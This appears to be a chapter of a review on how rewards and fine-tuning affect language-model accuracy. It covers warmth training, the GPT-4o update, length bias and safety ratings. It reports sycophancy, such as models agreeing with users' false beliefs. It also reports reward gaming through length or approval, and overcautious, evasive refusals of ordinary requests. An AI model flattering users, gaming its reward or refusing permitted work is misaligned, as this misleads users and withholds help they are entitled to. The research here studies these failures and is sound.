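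## Warmth and user approval: a fine-tuning experiment and the GPT-4o update

Developers can also train a model to sound friendly without any input from raters. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on answers rewritten in a warmer tone. The models then made more factual errors, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

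### Rewriting answers for tone

The researchers started with ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations donated by ChatGPT users. They drew equal numbers of factual, technical, creative, advice and other requests, along with some that ChatGPT had refused. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers.

The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite every answer. According to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed it to keep all facts and technical content unchanged, add little length, express empathy, validate the user's feelings, and write "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend". They checked the result by comparing 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

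They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten answers. To measure warmth, they used GPT-2, a small language model, to compare how probable a text was after openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the new answers warmer.

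The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and disinformation such as conspiracy theories. The researchers reworded the medical exam questions to sound like a user asking about a relative. GPT-4o graded the answers, and people checked a sample of its grades. The researchers counted refusals as correct on the disinformation test and excluded them from the others, so the error rate on those other tests is the share of attempted answers that were wrong.

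### More errors for sad or mistaken users

Before the warmth training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After controlling for model and task, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.4 points. In their abstract, they report increases of 10 to 30 points. Those figures are higher than the average for any of the four tests and presumably come from particular models and conditions.

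They also added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 when the user admired or deferred to the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

False beliefs had a similar effect to sadness. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm one replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

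Other errors are less blatant. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

### Was warmth the cause?

Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar facts showed that fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the data. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. After this "cold" training, the change in errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

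This control was strongest for the two open models, Qwen and Llama 70B, which the researchers trained with the same settings for both tones. For GPT-4o, they used a lower learning rate for the cold version because its training was less stable. The lower rate could account for some of the difference between the warm and cold GPT-4o.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on arithmetic problems and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, except that Llama 8B's MMLU score fell by 8.6 points. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests would have seen little wrong with four of the five models. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

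Asking three of the models to be warm through a system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) also caused errors. The effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning, though it reached 14 points for Qwen when users stated a false belief.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many, and trained models on three versions of it. The first version kept ChatGPT's original answers, the second used warm rewrites, and the third varied the tone by subject. The table shows their results averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model.

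| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76% | 69% | 71% | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 56% | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| MedQA | 64% | 59% | 59% | 60% |
| Empathy score (CounselBench) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

Training on the original answers lowered performance on these three tests as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long chat conversations and short factual tests. Their results on these tests show no additional harm from warmth.

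But the larger dataset may have caused so much general damage that it hid any effect of tone. These averages also exclude questions from sad or mistaken users, for whom Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest effects. And the TruthfulQA and MedQA questions were multiple choice, which gives a model less room to be agreeable than an open answer does. The cold control is better evidence about the smaller amount of training in the original study. A stronger test would also train the same five models on the 1,617 conversations with their original answers.

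These fine-tuning experiments show what demonstrations can do when a developer asks for warmth, even if the instructions also say to keep the facts. None of them trained a model on raters' choices or with a reward model, so they don't show whether rewarding answers that people like has the same effect. OpenAI has published some evidence on that question.

### OpenAI adds users' votes to the reward

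On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The failure led the company to instruct contractors to mark down flattery.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback, which pushed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

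A simplified version of such a reward is

$$R = R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{user}}$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' votes. Suppose a user insists that the heating value of coke is 28.0. The main reward might score a polite correction one point above agreement, while the reward for user approval scores agreement two points above the correction. The correction then wins only if $w$ is below 0.5. Above that, training favours agreement even though the main reward is the same as before. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its own, but the company did say that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

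Users' votes contain information about accuracy. Someone who runs a suggested command and gets an error message has good reason to press thumbs-down, and OpenAI said a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a person who asks a factual question often can't check the reply, and one who already believes a wrong answer may give the correct one a thumbs-down.

The votes may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked good separately may have combined to cause the problem. The company didn't publish a comparison with the votes removed, so we don't know how much they contributed.

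### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI tested the model before release. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had tests for hallucination, but it used them mainly to track progress rather than to block a launch. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

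User approval was therefore both a reward in training and a reason to release the updated model. If users like being agreed with, a trial that measures what they like will not reveal that a model has learned to agree too much. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they had only an impression to offer, and the numbers were favourable.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers test models early and to give hands-on testing more weight. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would change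 how it uses feedback to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

OpenAI documented sycophancy, but neither account gives a factual error rate for the update or the version it replaced. A model that endorses more of its users' false claims will make more false statements in those conversations, but we can't infer from this whether the update also made more errors on neutral questions.

### Meta's reward for hearts

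Meta published a more controlled test of user approval as a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The test used the heart emoji, or Love reaction, that people can leave on an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B model. The training reward for all three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

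In a live trial, the version with the middle weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. Both scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness fell more at the higher weight, while safety fell by a similar amount at both. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. With too much weight on hearts, a model could also learn to finish with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation.

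The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on raters' choices, so it doesn't measure factual accuracy. Still, this trial changed only the weight on approval, so readers can isolate its effect, which they can't do from OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o. Han and colleagues advise developers to use the predicted hearts alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because the score mainly captures positive tone.

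### Agreement in preference data

Users aren't the only people who favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in the choices of paid raters. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, assertive or empathetic. They then fitted the formula

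$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters favoured that feature when the other features were the same. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a large preference model (also called a reward model) trained on the same data.

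Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters preferred, though it did not always rank first. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, such as from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a log-odds weight of about 0.24. This effect is small, but if two answers are otherwise equal, training will still push the model towards the one with the higher score.

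The same study tested Claude 2's preference model on 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user who asked for a comment. The model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had chosen each from 4,096 attempts using another preference model. The bare corrections contained no explanation, so the 95% may partly reflect higher scores for detailed answers. The 45% is a fairer measure of how often the preference model scored a sycophantic answer above a truthful one, though it covers only the hardest cases.

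Crowdworkers also compared the explained corrections with the sycophantic answers. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they weren't the people who held the false beliefs, who might well have been worse judges.

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether selecting answers with this preference model made sycophancy worse. When the preference model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant agreed with false beliefs less often. But some kinds of sycophancy, including biased feedback on users' work, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

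In another test, a model prompted to be sycophantic produced 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. The Claude 2 preference model selected a sycophantic answer in about 75% of cases, while a perfect judge of truth would have done so in about 25%. The preference model therefore often selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

### When agreement is right

Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid user claims from invalid ones in three preference datasets. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

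| Claims by the user | Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. This makes it harder to blame sycophancy on raters generally liking flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could still learn the wrong lesson from good data. If most users in the dataset are right, rewarding accurate agreement may teach the model that agreement itself is rewarded.

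The largest number in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly preferred less agreeable answers to the same kind of claim. The datasets also differ in prompts and models, so the difference in results may not be due to who did the judging. But it fits OpenAI's experience that users' own votes can favour agreement when they shouldn't.

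The study also tested written criteria directly, using an AI judge instead of raters. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, including empathy and supportiveness, and had Claude Opus write a grading guide for each, without mentioning sycophancy in the request. The guide for supportiveness still rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

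For each value, one copy of a small Llama model was trained with a guide that emphasized the value and another with a guide that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite and 37.9% with a neutral guide. Emphasizing the value produced more inappropriate agreement than favouring its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

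Unlike most of the evidence on rating instructions, this experiment deliberately changed the instructions and measured the trained model. The effect was real but small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Twenty values picked at random gave differences in both directions. The experiment measured inappropriate agreement, including agreement with moral claims and with users' views of themselves, so the result isn't a hallucination rate.

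### Training for warmth and accuracy together

One remedy is to ask for warmth only where it helps, which Shi and colleagues first tried with prompts. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm everywhere lowered its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional matters and directness on factual ones gave the highest TriviaQA score of any they tried.

They then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples from the same kinds of tasks as their tests. In one version, every answer was warm. In the other, only emotional support was warm. Answers about mathematics, logic and law were direct, medical and safety answers were professional, and replies to users seeking agreement were firm.

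Even the version with only warm answers did little harm to factual accuracy. The three models' TruthfulQA scores fell by 2 points at most, and Llama's TriviaQA score didn't change. This is good evidence that a model can learn a warm tone without forgetting facts. It's less clear how well the result would carry over to other uses, because the training examples came from datasets closely matched to the tests.

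Honesty under pressure was harder to preserve. After warm training, all three models scored lower on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts under pressure what it otherwise states to be true. Llama lost 23 points, Qwen 9 and DeepSeek 13. When the tone varied by task, Llama lost 8 points and DeepSeek 6, while Qwen gained 20. Llama also resisted sycophancy more often, but still in only 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%. So warmth may not be the main reason that fine-tuned models forget facts, but training for it on every task still seems to make them more likely to contradict themselves under pressure.

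*FIGS* (2026) found a related problem in current assistants. It tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations of several turns. With an ordinary system prompt, they were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Prompting them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven then failed significantly more often to validate users when appropriate, and about half of the new failures were severe. When the prompt explicitly allowed warmth, two of the four models tested still became too cold more often.

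## Answer length: rewards for detail and requests for brevity

Raters can favour long answers or short ones, and either preference can make an assistant less accurate. A longer answer usually makes more claims, any of which could be wrong. But an answer of only a few words leaves little room to express doubt or to tell the user that the question is based on a false assumption.

Suppose a model gets each claim right 95% of the time and its errors are independent. An answer with 10 claims then has a 60% chance of containing no errors (0.95^10), and an answer with 30 claims has a 21% chance. The average number of errors rises from 0.5 to 1.5, but the longer answer also gives the reader 19 more true claims on average. FActScore would be the same for both because it measures the share of claims that are correct.

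Longer answers are also harder to check. A rater with three minutes has 18 seconds for each of 10 claims but only 6 seconds for each of 30.

### Running out of reliable facts

In practice, accuracy per claim also falls as answers get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, changing only the requested length. At 100 words, 94.5% of the claims were correct, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. Assuming they had five times as many claims, the 500-word biographies had 4.8 times as many true claims as the 100-word ones and 8.6 times as many false ones. For descriptions of things other than people, accuracy fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%.

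To test whether an early mistake leads to later ones, the researchers put a false date of birth or a similar error in the opening sentence and had GPT-4o continue. The rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%). The amount of preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% correct whether it followed a short section or a long one.

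Accuracy did depend on how much the model had to write on one topic. When it wrote 400 words on either a person's early life or their career, 86.0% of the claims were correct, compared with 88.3% when it split the 400 words between the two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less certain ones. In one example, a 100-word biography of an Indian judge dated his appointment as chief justice to February 2010, while the 200-word version gave the year as 2009.

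So the assumption of independent errors is roughly right, but the constant 95% overstates the accuracy of long answers. The study used only one model, and its automatic fact-checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the downward trend.

### How much of RLHF's gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much RLHF relies on longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data: WebGPT, in which people compared answers to questions; Stack, which used upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, which consisted of AI-generated conversations in which one reply was deliberately worse.

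To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into groups that differed by no more than 20 tokens, then compared rewards before and after RLHF within each group. Any gain within a group must come from something other than length. They also trained models with a reward that ignored everything except length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer earned 1 and a 78-token answer earned 0.5, whether or not either was true. The table gives the results. The win rates are against the model before RLHF, as judged by AI systems that simulate human raters.

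| Preference data | Average length, before → after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% is probably the least certain figure in the table, because few WebGPT answers before RLHF were as long as those after it. When the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

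AI judges may also favour long answers, but that would only partly explain why the length-only reward did so well. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. The model trained on length won 56% of the time with shorter answers, which averaged 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model prevented padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

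People had a fairly weak preference for length, picking the longer answer in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length across several answers to the same prompt. Reward models similarly exaggerated a slight bias against hedging. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs and were confident mainly where the longer answer had won. When the models were confident but wrong, they had usually scored the longer answer higher.

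Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On Stack, RLHF with the balanced data produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 257 for ordinary RLHF, and judges preferred them 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data predicted only 52.6% of choices, hardly better than chance. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward worked no better. The reward failed to rise during training on WebGPT and Stack, and on RLCD the answers were shorter but won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF.

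The study measured what judges preferred, not how many claims were true. A longer answer may be more useful, so rewarding length doesn't necessarily reward errors.

### FLAME: detail and error in the same model

In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues ran a pilot study of factual errors in biographies written by Llama 2 7B. To get accurate training examples, they gave the model a search tool, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the model to write biographies without the tool. It scored 35.7 after training on the biographies written with search, compared with 37.9 after training on its own less accurate biographies written without it.

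Preference training made the difference much larger. The score fell to 23.5 when the tool-assisted biographies were the preferred answers and the model's own were the rejected ones. It was 41.6 when both answers came from the model and a fact-checker chose the better one. The tool-assisted biographies were much more accurate on average than the pairs' preferred answers in the second case, but they probably contained facts the model hadn't learned, which is the problem Schulman described for demonstrations.

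In the main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 70B to follow instructions of all kinds, starting with 3,200 human-written demonstrations. Before this training, when prompted with a few worked examples, the model wrote biographies averaging 15.3 correct claims and 13.5 wrong ones. Afterward, they averaged 21.1 correct and 26.8 wrong. The demonstrations had taught the model to write more, and most of the additional claims were wrong.

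In the next stage, DPO, the fine-tuned model scored several of its own answers on how well they followed the instruction, and the best and worst became a preference pair. No people rated the answers at this stage. DPO increased the average length of biographies by 22%, the number of correct claims by 17% and the number of wrong claims by 31%.

FLAME changes both stages, but only for prompts that call for facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee. It leaves training unchanged for other prompts, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual prompts, the original model, rather than people, writes the demonstrations, so they are less likely to contain facts that are new to it. The preference stage also adds a second kind of pair, made up of the answers that a fact-checker with a search tool finds to have the highest and lowest shares of correct claims.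 The researchers discard a pair if its two answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction.

| Training | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | FActScore | Win rate against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 | 27.1% |
| Ordinary training: human demonstrations and instruction pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 | 50% by definition |
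| Human demonstrations and factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1 | 40.8% |
| Human demonstrations and both kinds of pair | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9 | 51.7% |
| FLAME: changed demonstrations and both kinds of pair | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 | 51.2% |

Training on factuality pairs alone made the model more accurate, but an AI judge rated it less helpful on general instructions. FLAME avoided that loss of helpfulness. Its biographies had more correct claims than those from ordinary training and 6.5 fewer wrong ones, so its higher score didn't come only from making fewer claims.

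When the researchers added factuality pairs to ordinary training, biographies became only 7% shorter but had 13% fewer wrong claims. Answers to general instructions stayed the same length. Examples from the study suggest that the model shortened biographies selectively, giving less detail about an obscure actress but still writing at length about a well-known person, whereas a uniform word limit would have shortened both.

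Ordinary preference training didn't lower the score on every test. On 241 factual prompts from the same benchmark as the general instructions, FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6, even though the number of wrong claims per answer rose from 29.0 to 34.6. On all three of the study's factual test sets, answers contained more correct claims after this training, as well as more wrong ones.

FLAME didn't recover all the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, either. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the original model scored 53.1 on biographies, higher than any fine-tuned version, though it made fewer correct claims. Meta's own chat version of the model, trained on commercial preference data, beat ordinary training in 66.2% of comparisons but scored only 33.2, with 43.6 wrong claims per biography. Its data and training differed in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparisons in the table.

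### When users ask for a short answer

Asking for short answers reduced errors in Zhao and colleagues' biographies, where the requests had no false premise to correct. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of asking for short answers when the request does contain a false premise. Phare is a benchmark from Giskard, a French company that sells testing services for AI systems. The project received funding from the European Union, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and Google DeepMind, whose parent company makes some of the tested models.

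The researchers based their questions on satirical articles in English, French and Spanish, but phrased them seriously. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. No country had such a plan, but one model answered that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

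Each of the 17 models answered about 430 questions with neutral instructions or none, and about 446 with instructions to be brief, such as "in a few words". Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether the model had passed off the satire as fact. Instructions to be brief significantly lowered resistance to misinformation in 11 models, including GPT-4o, Mistral Large and all three Claude models. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 84% to 64%. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

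In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) attributes the result to the length of a good rebuttal, which leaves a model that must be brief to either make up a short answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question. This is plausible, but the benchmark's judges also accepted a brief statement that the model wasn't aware of any such event. Alternatively, an instruction to be brief may make a bare answer, such as the name of a country, more likely than a sentence that challenges the question. Phare didn't test these explanations against each other.

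The reported effect is specific to questions drawn from satire, so it doesn't mean that short answers are generally less accurate. "24.8" completely and correctly answers a question about the heating value of coke. But if someone asks why coke yields 28.0, the answer needs to correct that figure before explaining anything, and a model that gives the shortest reply that fits the question might explain the wrong number.

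Phare also changed only the prompt, not the training data. It shows that existing models handle false premises worse when told to be brief, but it doesn't show that training on concise answers would have the same effect. The effect of training would depend partly on whether raters marked down a correction for being longer than the answer it replaced.

All 17 models are now old. In *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, Berenstein (2025) covered newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and reported that reasoning models were no better than others at resisting false premises in leading questions. The post included no new results on instructions to be brief.

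### Length as part of the reward

Since 2025, several research groups have put length or detail directly into the reward for reinforcement learning. Developers who reward only the share of correct claims risk training a model to say very little. *Only Say What You Know* gives this as the reason that one such method also rewards detail and relevance. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses the reward

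$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that a fact-checker supports. $B$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and general quality.

The value of $\lambda$ determines whether adding doubtful claims raises the reward. Suppose an answer has 10 claims, 9 of them correct, and the model could add 10 more, of which 6 would be correct. The first term would fall from 0.82 to 0.71, and the logarithm would rise by 0.47. If the judge's verdict stays the same, the longer answer gets a higher reward whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.22, even though it adds four errors.

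This kind of reward can also make answers less detailed. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran a method with the same first term on a smaller training budget. The share of correct claims rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other factual prompts, about a tenth of the published gains, while the level of detail fell. The smaller budget may explain much of the shortfall.

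An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers more strongly. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that penalizes an answer for any factual inconsistency. If each claim independently had a 95% chance of being correct and the checker made no mistakes, a 10-claim answer would escape the penalty 60% of the time and a 30-claim answer 21% of the time.

When *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image descriptions, removed the length control from its reward, captions became shorter than before training. They scored worse on one of three quality tests, though slightly better on the other two. The paper suggests that the model may have been avoiding hallucinations by leaving things out. An upper limit on length didn't prevent this, but a lower limit did.

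Rewards based on whether an answer meets a list of requirements can instead encourage longer answers. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning made answers much longer, and failures on the requirements to avoid hallucination rose by about 2%. The researchers think the model wrote more to satisfy more requirements. When they then penalized long reasoning (the text a model writes before its answer), accuracy on their main test fell from 24.6% to 20.9%. That test measured overall task success, so we can't tell from the drop whether the shorter output contained fewer false claims.

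Other work on length penalties also leaves their effect on factual accuracy unclear. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found that answers grew rapidly without a penalty, but it compared their length, not their accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that accuracy on reasoning problems can collapse when a penalty makes the output too short for the model to work out the answer. Recalling a fact usually takes fewer steps, so the same limit might reduce accuracy less on factual questions. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a length penalty with rewards for factuality, so it is hard to tell which one caused a change in accuracy.

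The closest evidence on fine-tuning for concise answers comes from the "cold" control in Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth experiment, where training on direct, concise answers did little or no harm to accuracy. But those answers were also rewritten to remove emotional language, so the experiment can't separate the effects of length and tone.

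## Safety labels: harmlessness ratings, refusals and evasive answers

Ratings that reward refusals can lower a model's hallucination rate but also lead it to give fewer correct answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collected one widely used set of such ratings.

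### Two tasks for Anthropic's raters

Raters chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into doing something harmful, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The main dataset contains about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

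Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. It selected them for the quality and variety of their conversations and didn't screen for accurate choices. When researchers later judged a sample of the same response pairs, they agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time.

The company told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But it didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Raters who didn't try a link were unlikely to look up a technical figure such as the heating value of coke. In the same dataset, Sharma and colleagues found a preference for answers that match the user's beliefs.

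The harmlessness comparisons had a different fault. Bai and colleagues think that a reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on harmful prompts. To give such replies, a model only has to learn to recognize harmful prompts, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Many early models in the project gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

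The researchers blamed how they collected the data. Raters picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there and usually got worse. The dataset so contained few examples of a very good response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the objection and tries to talk the user out of the plan. The researchers partly fixed the problem by including more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised others to have raters choose the better reply in both tasks.

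Anthropic's ratings seem to have made the credit for a non-answer ($a$ in the first section's incentive model) high for prompts that looked dangerous and low for ordinary questions. In one test, the preference model compared two replies to a user who wanted to understand US presidential elections. In one reply, the assistant said it didn't know and suggested Google. The other was a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250 (the correct figures are 538 and 270). The preference model strongly favoured the false explanation.

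This was the worst of three cases in which the preference model was confidently wrong. In all three, it scored a sophisticated but misleading answer above an admission of ignorance. The election example may exaggerate the problem, because people wrote both replies and the preference model was trained only on text written by models. The model's overall accuracy on this set of comparisons was 86%.

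A preference model trained mainly on one kind of rating did much worse than chance on the other, so it tended to rank those replies in the wrong order. Training on both kinds largely solved this, especially in larger models. A model that has learned when to refuse a harmful request may still penalize an honest "I don't know" in reply to a question about electors.

### Rules against evasion

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to train an assistant that would explain its objections to harmful requests instead of answering evasively. Anthropic started with models it had trained with human ratings of helpfulness only. For harmlessness, it replaced human ratings with those of an AI model that followed written principles. When people compared the finished models, Anthropic told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

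This rule only breaks ties, so if a rater thinks an explanation is even slightly more harmful than "I can't answer that", the evasive reply still wins. A model that can't predict how raters will judge its explanation may therefore do better by evading.

More recent work supports giving reasons for refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the answers in safety-training data into the refusal itself, often a stock phrase, and the reason for it. Models trained on the reasons alone turned down fewer harmless requests and seldom became less safe. The paper's analysis suggests that stock phrases teach a model to react to superficial features of a prompt instead of its meaning. The largest models in the study had 80 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

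Meta kept helpfulness and safety ratings separate for longer. Its raters judged the two in separate tasks, and the company trained a reward model for each (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). During reinforcement learning, only the safety score counted if Meta had marked the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, only the helpfulness score counted.

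Separate reward models make it easier to find out why an answer scored badly. But under this rule, an answer to a marked prompt earned nothing extra for being useful. A bare refusal earned the same reward as an informative, harmless answer with the same safety score.

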